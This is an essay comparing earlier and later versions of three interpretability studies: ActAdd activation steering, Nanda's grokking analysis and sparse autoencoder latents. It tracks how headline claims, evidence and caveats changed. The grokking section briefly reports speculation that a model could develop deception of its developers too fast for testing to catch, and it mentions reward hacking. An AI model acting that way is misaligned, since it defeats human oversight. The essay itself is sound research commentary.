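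A careful reader of the tables in v5 could have doubted the headline claim. In the abstract, the authors claimed the state of the art "using models including LLaMA-3 and OPT", but they didn't mention that on sentiment, ActAdd was ahead only when it ran on a newer model than its rivals. This is a problem for Carlini's advice to state a clean version of a result in the abstract, which only works if the clean version is true.

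### The text without the claim

The ICLR text has the same title as v5. In its abstract, Turner and colleagues wrote that ActAdd "does not achieve SOTA" (state of the art) and that they would explore its benefits and drawbacks. Between the two versions, they reran the comparison with 2,000 items from RealToxicityPrompts and five repeats, and added a second test on text from /pol/, a notoriously abusive message board. They also added Language Model Arithmetic (LMA), which combines the predictions of several models, and a variant of LMA with a classifier. This time every method steered a model from the LLaMA-3 family.

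| Method | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxicity, /pol/ | Disfluency, RealToxicityPrompts | Disfluency, /pol/ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | .127 | .323 | 16.0 | 19.3 |
| ActAdd | .101 | .305 | 20.4 | 48.0 |
| LMA with classifier | .090 | .205 | 16.1 | 18.7 |
| PREADD | .099 | .234 | 16.7 | 19.3 |
| FUDGE | .103 | .269 | 16.2 | 20.5 |
| LMA | .104 | .232 | 15.8 | 17.9 |
| SelfDebias | .123 | .299 | 18.2 | 22.8 |

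On RealToxicityPrompts, ActAdd reduced toxicity from .127 to .101 (20 per cent). The best method, LMA with a classifier, reduced it to .090 (29 per cent). ActAdd came third of the six methods, close behind PREADD. Its text was 28 per cent more disfluent than the unsteered model's, while the best method's was hardly more disfluent.

On /pol/ the result was much worse. ActAdd reduced toxicity by 6 per cent, from .323 to .305. All five rivals did better, and the best reduced it by 37 per cent, to .205. ActAdd also raised disfluency from 19.3 without steering to 48.0, close to the 54.6 that the paper had earlier called too high for practical use. The 54.6 comes from a different experiment, so the comparison is rough.

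ActAdd had mixed results on sentiment steering. When steering from positive to negative, it changed the sentiment 40 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the unsteered model and 47 per cent for the best competing method. From negative to positive, the figures were 35, 20 and 46 per cent. ActAdd clearly had an effect and beat some older methods, but LMA succeeded more often in both directions without making the text less fluent.

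The authors explained in their limitations section why they dropped the claim. They wrote that ActAdd had at first seemed to achieve the state of the art, but stronger methods had since come out, and standardised tests on /pol/ showed that it did not reliably outperform other methods across datasets. They also reported that it substantially increased perplexity.

New competition explains only part of the change. PREADD was already a baseline in v5, where its score was worse than ActAdd's and its disfluency was four times as high. In the ICLR text, PREADD had slightly lower toxicity than ActAdd on RealToxicityPrompts, much lower toxicity on /pol/, and better fluency on both. The ICLR text compared the two methods on the same kind of model and with the same measure of fluency, whereas v5 had set new results beside numbers from someone else's paper. ActAdd's apparent lead over PREADD had depended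 on that uneven comparison.

The authors weakened other claims too. They wrote in the v5 abstract that ActAdd preserved performance on unrelated tasks, but in the ICLR abstract that it does so "sometimes". They ended the v5 abstract by saying that ActAdd demonstrated the power of activation engineering, the general practice of steering models through their activations, but in the ICLR conclusion they wrote of "the potential promise" instead.

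The ICLR text on Leech's site also drops the idea about goals. In v5 the authors still speculated that steering changed the mixture of goals active in a model, and wrote in the conclusion that the technique let users reweight those goals. They removed this speculation without ever having run an experiment on goals in language models.

One sentence in the discussion of alignment seems to have been missed in the revision. It says that activation engineering can redirect a model's behaviour "without damaging general performance", which is hard to reconcile with the paper's limitations section. The factual recall test on ConceptNet supports this claim, but the fluency figures contradict it.

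Some claims stayed the same or became stronger. The authors had also tested topics besides weddings, and in v5 they reported that steering made completions more relevant to every topic except art, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. For the ICLR text they repeated the test with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 1,000 completions per topic, and reported a gain of 5 to 25 per cent on all topics. They also kept the wedding result, with more than 90 per cent success against about 2 per cent.

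They also covered earlier and parallel work more fully. A table of steering methods put ActAdd in the same cell as inference-time intervention, which another group had developed independently, and they presented activation engineering as a way to unify existing research. Two years of related work had made the original claim to be first much less important. Leech's summary at the top of the page, with his own question mark, calls ActAdd "the first?" alignment method to need no training data or gradient descent.

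### Why the claim changed, and where it survives

The label "ICLR 2025 version" could refer to either a submitted version or one that ICLR accepted. Leech's site lists the work as a preprint and links to its OpenReview page, where authors can revise a paper during review.

The timing suggests that the authors changed the claim while ICLR was considering the paper. The full-paper deadline for ICLR 2025 was at the beginning of October 2024, and v5, posted to arXiv that month, still made the claim. But the authors attribute the change to better rival methods and their own new tests, and don't mention a reviewer asking for it. The acknowledgments in v5 thank an anonymous reviewer from another conference, ICML, for "extremely thoughtful comments", so at least one outside reviewer had commented on the work before v5, which kept the claim.

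arXiv still has the claim. The catalogue record for *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* in the Astrophysics Data System, which indexes arXiv papers, also carries the v5 abstract. Someone who finds the paper through a search engine, reads the abstract and cites it will therefore repeat a claim that its authors have given up. They could correct this by uploading the ICLR text as a new version.

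Leech's page has a milder form of the same problem. The summary at the top describes control over a model's output "without damaging the model's performance", while the disfluency figures are in the full text. A visitor who reads only the summary will get the claim as it stood in 2023.

### Later tests of steering

Other researchers have since built on ActAdd and tested similar methods. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, by Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, averages the differences over many pairs of examples instead of using one, and adds the vector at every token after the user's prompt. The original post had mentioned averaging as something the team hadn't yet tried, which might remove the noise from choosing one particular pair of prompts. Turner is a co-author of the Llama 2 paper, and its lead author, Nina Rimsky, also worked on the refusal paper.

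Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, an ICLR workshop paper, found that averaging over more examples brings diminishing returns at around 80. They also found that this family of methods is reliable only on inputs similar to those used to make the vector, and that steering vectors increase a model's perplexity, though less so in larger models. The increase in perplexity agrees with the fluency problem in the ICLR text. The limit to similar inputs may help explain why a vector made from two words did so much worse on /pol/ than on RealToxicityPrompts, but nobody in the ActAdd project tested that.

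*Steering off Course*, a conference paper from July 2025, is more critical. It tested steering methods on a range of models and found that on many of them the methods brought no improvement and sometimes made things worse. The paper attributes this to flawed assumptions behind the methods. Successive versions of the ActAdd paper had added models, but a method can work on four or five models and fail on the next.

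The original post had left open whether steering works better than prompting. In AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, prompting did better than every steering method tested. In the ICLR text, by contrast, ActAdd beat prompting on sentiment, with 40 per cent success against 27 per cent when shifting from positive to negative. The prompt in that comparison was probably not a good one, since it barely improved on the unsteered model's 21 per cent. AxBench is the better guide for anyone deciding whether to steer a model or give it better instructions.

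## Grokking: a wide-ranging post becomes a paper about measurement

Turner's team gave up their headline claim after it failed new tests. Neel Nanda's work on grokking changed at least as much between a 2022 post and a 2023 paper, but hardly any of the post's claims had failed. Nanda and his new co-authors chose to lead with a different claim.

A network that groks gets every training example right early on but fails on examples it hasn't seen. With continued training, it keeps failing for thousands of rounds, then learns fairly quickly to answer nearly all the unseen examples too. When researchers at OpenAI reported this in 2022, it was unclear why a network with a perfect score on its training data would keep changing.

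*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) explains how a small network that had grokked computes its answers. Lieberum did some of the early experiments, and Nanda led the rest and wrote the text. Five months later, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) returned to the same kind of network, with three more authors. arXiv had rejected the post but accepted the rewritten paper. Nanda and colleagues uploaded v1 on 12 January 2023 and v3 on 19 October. ICLR published the paper between those dates, so the latest arXiv version is newer than the conference version.

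### Addition on a clock face

The network's task was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 is 37. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4.

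The network was a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the kind of network behind chat models, with 512 neurons and four attention heads, which move information between tokens. Training included weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each step, so only parameters that keep improving the answers stay large. The network had memorised its training sums after about 1,400 epochs, or passes through the data, but took about 10,000 to get nearly all the unseen sums right.

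By then it was using trigonometry:

1. It places each number on a circle, storing a as cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. It combines the two positions with the formulas cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which it gets from cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
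4. It does this for several frequencies and adds the scores.

The sum 5 + 4 with a modulus of 7 and a frequency of 1 shows how this works. Each number is one seventh of a turn, or 51.4 degrees, further round than the last, so 5 sits at (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 at (−0.90, −0.43). The formulas in step 2 give a cosine of 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 and a sine of 0.87 + 0.10 = 0.97, which is the position of 2. The scores in step 3 are then:

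| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With a modulus of 113, the best scores lie much closer together. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its two scores add up to almost zero. The network described in both texts relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

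Nanda hadn't expected any of this. He found the procedure by using a Fourier transform, a standard technique, to rewrite the network's parameters and activations as combinations of waves, and noticing that only a few of the waves remained.

### What the post claimed, and how firmly

Nanda began three parts of the post with a note on how sure he was.

| Claim in the post | Nanda's confidence | Place in the paper |
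|---|---|---|
| The network adds by the trigonometric procedure | "Pretty confident" | Main result |
| The procedure develops smoothly, long before scores on unseen sums improve | Stated as a finding, with a "shakier" account of how and why | Main result |
| Several other toy tasks show sudden improvement in training | Confident | An appendix |
| Grokking happens when such a task meets limited data and weight decay | Confident for the toy tasks, but the explanation "could easily be totally wrong" | An appendix |
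| Sudden improvements happen everywhere, including in large models | A prediction, labelled speculation | Not in the main text |
| Dangerous abilities might therefore appear without warning | "Highly speculative" | Not in the main text |

Nanda called the link between grokking and phase changes his most important claim, although the algorithm was the best-supported result. He used "phase change" to mean a period of training in which a network's performance on a task improves very quickly after a long plateau. He declined to define the term more precisely.

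Nanda's evidence came from four small tasks: modular addition, adding five-digit numbers, continuing a repeated sequence, and finding the one large number in a list. With plentiful data, networks learned all four in sudden steps and didn't grok. In five-digit addition, each digit of the answer had its own step. When he cut the data and added weight decay, the networks grokked. For five-digit addition he used 700 examples out of about ten billion possible ones, so it is hard to argue that the network was filling small gaps between sums it had already seen.

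He attributed the sudden steps to abilities that need two components, each useless without the other. Training hardly strengthens either at first, but as one improves, the other becomes more useful and progress speeds up. Memorising doesn't need this coordination, so it comes first. Weight decay still favours the general rule in the end, because a lookup table of memorised answers grows with the number of examples and a rule does not.

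Nanda then suggested that the smooth training curves of large models might be the sum of many tiny phase changes. If so, a model could develop an ability, such as deceiving its developers, too quickly for continuous testing to catch it in a clumsy early form. He thought grokking was probably irrelevant to large models, because they seldom see the same data twice. He also admitted that he had done the project because it caught his interest on holiday, and had worked out its relevance to alignment afterwards.

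The post's notes on confidence are unusually clear, but in the list of key claims near the top, Nanda wrote that grokking "is really about phase changes" without mentioning the doubts he expressed further down.

### A gradual account of the same network

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the new authors, suggested organising the paper around progress measures. These are quantities that change smoothly during training and reveal an ability before it shows up in the ordinary scores. Nanda and colleagues defined two, both based on loss, a number that is lower when the network gives more probability to the right answer:

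- For **restricted loss**, they keep only the parts of the network's output that depend on a + b at the five key frequencies, plus a constant, and measure the loss of what remains. It falls as the trigonometric procedure gets better, even while leftover memorisation is spoiling the answers to unseen sums.
- For **excluded loss**, they do the opposite. They remove the key frequencies, keep everything else, and measure the loss on the training sums. A network that has only memorised hardly suffers, because memorised answers are spread over all the frequencies. A network that relies on trigonometry suffers badly.

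Nanda had already used excluded loss in the post, removing one frequency at a time, along with a measure he called trig loss, which was nearly the same as restricted loss. These measures were supporting evidence in the post, but the paper took its title from them.

The stages of training changed as well:

| Post | Epochs | Paper | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,000 | Memorisation | 0–1,400 |
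| Interpolation | 1,000–9,000 | Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 |
| Generalisation | 8,000–12,000 | Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 |
| Cleaning up noise | 9,000–13,000 | | |
| Stability | From 13,000 | A final stable phase, left out of the count | From 14,000 |

During circuit formation, the ordinary scores barely change, but excluded loss rises steadily, so the network must be relying more and more on the key frequencies. During cleanup, weight decay removes the memorised answers and the network suddenly does well on unseen sums.

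The post describes a separate generalisation stage, in which Nanda thought the trigonometric circuit developed rapidly, in a phase change of its own. He took this as support for his view that all circuits form abruptly, though he conceded that he had formed that view after seeing the results. In the paper, the circuit is in place well before the jump, and Nanda and colleagues wrote in the abstract that grokking comes from "the gradual amplification of structured mechanisms" rather than a sudden shift. The two accounts are compatible, since the post had also stressed smooth progress before the jump, and restricted loss in the paper still bends sharply when grokking begins. But the main emphasis moved from abrupt change in the post to gradual change in the abstract.

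The new name also slightly overstates what the measures can do. Computing either loss requires knowing the key frequencies, which the authors found by analysing the finished network. They suggested a version that tries all 56 frequencies and takes the largest effect, but said they couldn't predict when a jump would come. The paper's definition of excluded loss also omits Nanda's caveat, in a footnote to the post, that this loss depends slightly on the unseen sums because he calculated it from the network's output on every pair.

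### More tests of the algorithm

The paper has much more evidence for the algorithm than the post, although the post already had some of the strongest. In both, a formula made only of waves at the five frequencies accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, and replacing those outputs with the formula's improves the answers.

For the paper, Nanda and colleagues added a fuller set of ablations. They found that 433 of the 512 neurons followed a simple wave pattern at a single frequency, and replacing those neurons with the pattern raised the loss by only 3 per cent. Deleting every frequency except the key ones from the outputs lowered the loss by 70 per cent. Deleting the ten directions through which the neurons pass on the key frequencies raised it from nearly zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing at random among 113 answers.

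In the post, Nanda said he had looked at several models "but not exhaustively", and he suggested trying more random seeds (different random starting points) as future work. Lawrence Chan, who joined for the paper, checked four more seeds. Each network used three or four key frequencies, which mostly differed between networks, and went through the same three phases. They all finished memorising at about the same time, but the later phases came at different times.

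After that the team varied the set-up:

- Networks trained on 60 per cent or more of the sums generalised at once, and those trained on 10 or 20 per cent never did within 40,000 epochs.
- With a modulus of 53, networks grokked only under stronger weight decay. With 401 they didn't grok at all, because they learned the rule immediately.
- Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay. A penalty on the absolute size of the parameters could not.

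These results make grokking look like a narrow state between memorising and learning straight away, which the post had already suggested.

The paper's broadest claim about the algorithm is in an appendix, where the authors wrote that every network trained with weight decay that generalised correctly used "some variation of" the trigonometric procedure. They listed 21 such networks besides the four seeds. The wave formula accounted for at least 84 per cent of the variation in the outputs of 20 of them. It accounted for only 64 per cent in the other, which they had trained on 80 per cent of the sums, so "some variation of" is a loose description of that network.

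The appendices have at least one mistake. The authors write in one paragraph, and again in a figure caption, that weaker weight decay makes grokking slower, but the epoch counts in that paragraph increase from about 3,000 for the weakest setting to 20,000 for the strongest. The mistake is still in the arXiv text after peer review.

### What moved and what disappeared

The authors moved the extra tasks to an appendix and used them mainly to show that grokking requires limited data. They put the theory that phase changes come from combining parts in a separate appendix, Appendix E, among further speculations, and warned there that the evidence for their explanation of grokking was only suggestive. In the main text, they reduced the discussion of deception to brief mentions of reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in its objective, as an example of an ability that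 can emerge abruptly.

The paper's structure, with one main theme and the speculation at the back, is close to what Nanda later advised in his guide to writing papers. In a review of his own work that he added to *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, he said that submitting to ICLR had made the writing, ideas and experiments much better and clearer, but had pushed some of the more interesting speculation into Appendix E. He gave Chan most of the credit for the improvement and didn't say which changes the reviewers had asked for.

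The paper's main text leaves out one unexplained result from the post. Nanda had trained his network for 50,000 epochs and saw a second, tiny phase change at about 43,000, when the network began to attend to the equals sign. He couldn't explain this, so he analysed the network as it stood before that point and said so in a footnote. The paper reports 40,000 epochs of training. This doesn't undermine its account of the first phase change, but a reader of the main text wouldn't learn that the network later changed again.

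In the arXiv abstract, Nanda and colleagues say they fully reverse-engineered the algorithm that "these networks" learned. The conference abstract ends with a broader claim, that it is possible to fully reverse engineer trained networks. Nanda wrote in his later review that even this small model has details the team didn't fully understand. He had listed some of them in the post, including a sixth frequency that the network stores and then seems not to use.

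Some readers' comments on the post were useful, though none overturned the main result. One commenter asked why training would strengthen a circuit that was still too weak to help, when weight decay penalises every extra parameter. Nanda guessed that the network was shedding memorised answers at the same time, but said he hadn't looked into it enough to be confident. The paper has better evidence on this, since the total size of the parameters falls during circuit formation while excluded loss rises. Another commenter argued that phase changes were a side effect of AdamW, the training method Nanda had used, but withdrew the argument in January 2023 after running simulations in which nothing grokked.

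A third called the post some of the most significant alignment work in recent years. Nanda replied that he wouldn't rank it that highly.

ICLR accepted the paper for an oral presentation and marked it as a top-25-per-cent paper. Nanda thought Twitter had done more than the conference to make the work known. The paper collected over 100 citations in less than a year, but he considered a fair number of them "semi-fake" because people cited it only to show that mechanistic interpretability existed as a field. He also thought that readers exaggerated how much grokking reveals about language models, and that his techniques were too specific to modular addition to be much use for studying those models.

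### The Clock and the Pizza

The claim that networks learn to add by rotating around a circle survived from post to paper. Zhong, Liu and colleagues soon tested it further in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), a NeurIPS paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They trained networks on modular addition and found that small changes in the settings or the random starting point could lead to a different algorithm. Some networks learned the procedure Nanda had described, which the paper calls the Clock. Others learned a previously undescribed one, the Pizza, and a single network could run more than one algorithm in parallel.

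In the Pizza algorithm the network also starts by placing both numbers on a circle, but then it takes the point halfway between them. On the dial of seven, 5 + 4, 6 + 3 and 1 + 1 all make 2, and their midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre. Every other answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. When two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, such as 6 and 3, their midpoint is close to the centre, where the lines meet, so the network has to depend on its other frequencies.

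A Clock network scores an answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), and a Pizza network multiplies that by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, the distance of the midpoint from the centre. Both use waves at a handful of frequencies, so the regular patterns that first led Nanda to the algorithm would show up in either kind of network and can't be used to distinguish them.

The paper's summary test for its extra networks is not decisive either. If a network used only the Pizza algorithm, the Clock formula would still explain about 81 per cent of the variation in its outputs (8/π², by a calculation that treats all pairs of numbers as equally common). Two of the five two-layer networks in the appendix scored 84 and 86 per cent. They may well have been noisy Clocks, but the scores alone don't establish that. The evidence for the main network is much stronger, because Nanda and colleagues checked its neurons one by one and tested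 their account with ablations. Zhong and colleagues did not dispute that some networks learn the Clock.

*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (NeurIPS 2025) cites both papers and suggests that the different algorithms may have in common the overall shape that a network's internal representations form, more than any individual feature. If so, "some variation of" the same procedure was a reasonable coarse description, but it would still mislead anyone who wanted to know how a particular network adds two numbers.

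The post's claim about the algorithm was better scoped than the paper's. Nanda claimed to understand one network, described how he had trained it, and admitted that he hadn't examined others thoroughly. The finding that other networks do something else doesn't contradict that claim. Near the end, he also remarked that a simpler network without attention had learned the same algorithm. That network adds its two inputs together at the start, much as a Pizza network does, so the remark may be wrong. The paper has far more evidence, but its check of other set-ups appears under a heading in which generalising models "consistently" use the procedure, and the sentence below it is safe only because of its conditions about weight decay and small transformers.

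The paper is more careful than the post about grokking in general. Nanda and colleagues called the paper a proof of concept, wrote that their measures were specific to small networks on one task, and left the theory of phase changes out of the argument. But in the abstract they explained "grokking" without limiting the explanation to modular addition, the only task on which they had tracked the measures.

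The post now includes a request to cite the 2023 paper, which has five authors and a new title. Anyone who does so for the post's most important claim, the theory of phase changes, will send readers to a paper that discusses it only in the appendices.

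## Sparse autoencoder units: two posts and a workshop paper become one conference paper

Nanda could reverse-engineer his grokking network once he noticed that it stored numbers as waves. Nobody knows what the corresponding parts of a language model are. Single neurons are poor candidates, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated subjects. From 2023, many researchers hoped to find these parts with sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's activations into pieces people can label.

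In the summer of 2024, a small MATS team reported that small sparse autoencoders miss features that larger ones find, and that the features found by a large one can often be split further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) combined these findings in a conference paper with a much broader title, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

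A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on a language model's activations. It has to describe each list of activations using only a few entries from a long dictionary of directions. The entries are called latents. For each token:

1. The encoder reads the activations x and gives every latent a strength of zero or more.
2. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results: x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …
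3. During training, the encoder and decoder adjust to keep this total small: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

Here f₁(x) is the strength of the first latent, d₁ is its direction and b is a constant. The squared term is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the real ones. The λ term is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero. In the team's autoencoders for GPT-2 small, a much smaller relative of GPT-2-XL, about 35 to 44 latents were active on an average token.

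Researchers then label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it. In one of these autoencoders, separate latents responded to Einstein, Tokyo and Paris.

Leask and Bussmann's team called a set of basic units for a model's computation canonical if it is unique (no other set is equally good), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its members can't be divided further). Earlier researchers had conjectured that a large enough autoencoder might find such "true features", but they had also seen latents split as autoencoders grew. Leask and Bussmann's team found the same in its own autoencoders. A latent for the word "talk" in an autoencoder with 24,576 latents became seven in one twice as large, including one for "talk" as a noun and one for "talk" at the start of a sentence.

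| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 13 July 2024 | Post on stitching autoencoders together, with two authors |
| 24 August 2024 | Post on meta-SAEs, with six authors |
| Autumn 2024 | Submission to ICLR |
| December 2024 | NeurIPS workshop paper on stitching, with six authors |
| 22 January 2025 | ICLR accepts the conference paper |
| February 2025 | Conference paper appears on arXiv |
| 25 April 2025 | Poster at ICLR, with eight authors |

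The preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), by Leask and colleagues, came after peer review, so arXiv has no earlier version to compare. However, the anonymous submission is in the repository of Durham University, where Leask was a doctoral student. The repository also gives the paper's acceptance date.

### Inserting latents into a smaller autoencoder

Bussmann and Leask (2024), in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, wanted to know what an autoencoder learns when it has more latents to work with. They trained eight on the activations going into layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. The smallest had 768 latents, and each of the others had twice as many as the one before, up to 98,304. They then compared the two smallest:

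1. For each of the 1,536 latents in the larger autoencoder, they found the latent in the smaller one with the most similar direction. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.
2. They inserted the latent into the smaller autoencoder on its own, so that its contribution joined the sum.
3. They checked whether the reconstruction error fell or rose.

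If the error falls, the latent has added information the smaller autoencoder lacked, and if it rises, that information was probably already there and is now counted twice. Bussmann and Leask called latents with a similarity of 0.7 or less "novel" and the rest "reconstruction" latents.

| Kind of latent | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (879) | 281 | 598 |

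Of the novel latents, 96 per cent improved the smaller autoencoder, but so did about a third of the reconstruction latents. The authors acknowledged that the 0.7 threshold was somewhat arbitrary. They picked it because most latents seemed to change from helping to hurting around there. Choosing the threshold this way will make the two groups look more distinct than they would in a fresh test.

One novel latent activated on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest match in the smaller autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.35 and activated on words such as "suggest" and "note". When the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller autoencoder's error was 0.59 higher than usual, about twice the larger autoencoder's increase.

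Adding all 657 novel latents reduced the smaller autoencoder's error by almost 10 per cent. The larger autoencoder's error was 18 per cent lower than the smaller one's, so the novel latents accounted for about half of the improvement. To get the rest, Bussmann and Leask replaced latents in the smaller autoencoder with the most similar ones from the larger. Most of these swaps raised the error slightly when made one at a time, but they reduced the number of active latents.

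The summary at the top of the post gives the proportion of novel latents as 35 per cent, but 657 out of 1,536 is 43 per cent. Bussmann and Leask didn't explain the difference. They may have averaged over several pairs of autoencoders.

They then built what they called Frankenstein autoencoders by combining novel latents from autoencoders of several sizes. One with about 40,000 latents had a lower reconstruction error than the ordinary one with 98,304. But these hybrids used far more latents per token. For example, one with 10,485 latents used 110, while an ordinary autoencoder of similar size used 44. A commenter pointed out that allowing more active latents lowers the error, so the error and the number of active latents have to be judged together. Bussmann and Leask agreed, and had already listed this problem among the post's limitations.

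Another commenter thought part of the error came from the encoder, which is too simple to find the best combination of directions. If so, a smaller autoencoder could reconstruct a text badly even when its dictionary contains the directions it needs. This wouldn't explain why a latent like "make sure" has no close match, but it would make reconstruction error a less direct measure of what the dictionary is missing.

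The workshop paper, *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, stayed close to the post. In the abstract, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) reported the same two kinds of latent in GPT-2 and in Pythia-410M, another small language model. They warned that researchers may be using autoencoders that miss features crucial to the task they are studying. This leaves open whether a sufficiently large autoencoder would find every such feature.

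### Training an autoencoder on another one's directions

Even if a large autoencoder found everything, its latents could still be combinations of simpler ones, because the penalty on active latents favours such combinations. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder can describe any coloured shape with six latents, two of which are active at a time, such as "blue" and "square". With nine latents, one for each combination, it needs only one active latent, such as "blue square", so the larger dictionary is sparser but its latents are less atomic.

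In *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024) tested for this by training a second autoencoder, which they called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions in one of the GPT-2 autoencoders from the earlier post. The meta-SAE's training data included no text or activations. It had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used four of them on average to rebuild each direction.

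The direction for Einstein became a sum of six meta-latents:

| Meta-latent | Strength |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 |
| German names, locations and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

Most of this makes sense, but electricity is an odd choice for Einstein. The authors suggested that relativity and quantum mechanics were too rare in the data to get their own meta-latents. Leask and colleagues mention only "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" in the conference paper's abstract, though a table in the paper includes all six.

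The sum is also only approximate. Bussmann and colleagues wrote in the post that the Einstein latent is more than the sum of its meta-latents, and that the remainder might be unique to Einstein or might be divisible too. They added that meta-latents aren't necessarily more basic than ordinary latents, and that a meta-SAE as large as the original autoencoder would relearn the original latents.

They also tried to use meta-latents to edit facts in GPT-2 small. Replacing the Tokyo latent with the Paris latent made the model associate Tokyo with France, French, Europe and the euro. With meta-latents, they could change some of these associations and leave others. They removed three meta-latents from the Tokyo direction (for cities, Japan and names starting with T) and added one from the Paris latent, for features of Romance languages. The model then favoured French and the euro for Tokyo, but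 still placed it in Japan and Asia.

This was less precise than it sounds. Before the edit, the model scored "Japan" as about 300 times as likely as "France", and afterwards as less than three times as likely. The authors could also move Tokyo to France with a meta-latent for words containing "us", which they couldn't satisfactorily explain. They tried only three cities, described the experiment as an informal case study and didn't check whether the edits damaged the model in other ways. But this was the only test in either post of whether meta-latents affect the model's behaviour in a sensible way.

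One commenter doubted that the method could show that latents are atomic, because a small, imprecise meta-SAE might compress even perfectly atomic latents by discarding rare properties. An author replied that ideal latents would have no structure connecting them, so a meta-SAE would find nothing. Researchers could test this by training a meta-SAE on an artificial set of atomic directions, but neither the post nor the conference paper includes such a test.

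### Two findings under one title

The conference paper's argument depends on both posts. The stitching experiment alone could suggest that researchers should train larger autoencoders, while the meta-SAE result alone could suggest using smaller ones, whose latents seem simpler. Together they support Leask and colleagues' conclusion that there is no single size at which an autoencoder learns a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features, because small autoencoders are incomplete and large ones aren't atomic.

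This argument is better than either post's, but it has a gap. The paper's main stitching results cover autoencoders with 768 to 12,288 latents, and the meta-SAE decomposed one with 49,152. Leask and colleagues therefore have to assume that both problems occur at the sizes in between and at much larger ones. This is plausible for GPT-2 small, since the reconstruction error was still falling at 98,304 latents, but some of that fall could come from splitting old latents rather than finding new ones.

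The conference paper also tests only two of the three properties of a canonical set. Its abstract uses stitching to argue against completeness and meta-SAEs to argue against atomicity, but no experiment was designed to test uniqueness. The closest is an appendix comparison of autoencoders of the same size, in which 94 per cent of the latents in one had a close match in the other. This suggests that different autoencoders largely agree, at least when they are the same size.

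The claim becomes more cautious from the title to the main text. In the title, Leask and colleagues say that sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units. In the abstract, they "cast doubt" on the belief that autoencoders do. In the introduction, they say that training larger autoencoders is unlikely to be enough to find canonical units, and that they are uncertain whether such units exist.

The title is justified if it means that autoencoders can't be relied on to find canonical units. A few clear failures are enough to support that claim, because the opposing view was a general hope. If the title means that no autoencoder for any model finds canonical units, two language models are far too few to support it. The title and abstract fit either reading. The title of the August post was already almost as broad, but its claim was only about atomicity.

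### Whether the evidence kept up

Some of the evidence did grow between the posts and the conference paper:

| Experiment | Posts | Conference paper |
|---|---|---|
| Stitching in GPT-2 small | Mainly 768 and 1,536 latents | Four steps, from 768 to 12,288 |
| Stitching in another model | Pythia-410M | Gemma 2 2B |
| Frankenstein autoencoders | Yes | No |
| Meta-SAE on the largest but one GPT-2 autoencoder | Yes | Yes |
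| Quiz on the meta-latents' labels | No | Yes |
| Meta-SAE on eight sizes of autoencoder at once | Yes | No |
| Editing facts about cities | Yes | No |
| Practical tests of autoencoders of each size | No | In an appendix |

The stitching result is stronger in the paper because it also holds for Gemma 2 2B, a much larger model than GPT-2 small. The Gemma autoencoders came from Gemma Scope, a public collection, which rules out a quirk of the team's own training. But the threshold of 0.7 didn't carry over, and the team lowered it to 0.4 for Gemma. A latent with a similarity of 0.5 would therefore be novel in GPT-2 and a reconstruction latent in Gemma. In the paper they call the threshold a heuristic based on exploratory analysis, but they leave out the post's remark that it was somewhat arbitrary. They also replaced the table of how many latents helped and hurt with graphs, so it is easier to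 see in the post that a third of the reconstruction latents helped.

One claim about stitching became more cautious in the conference paper. According to the workshop paper's abstract, reconstruction error decreases at every step as latents move from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. In the conference paper, the steps improve reconstruction "on average".

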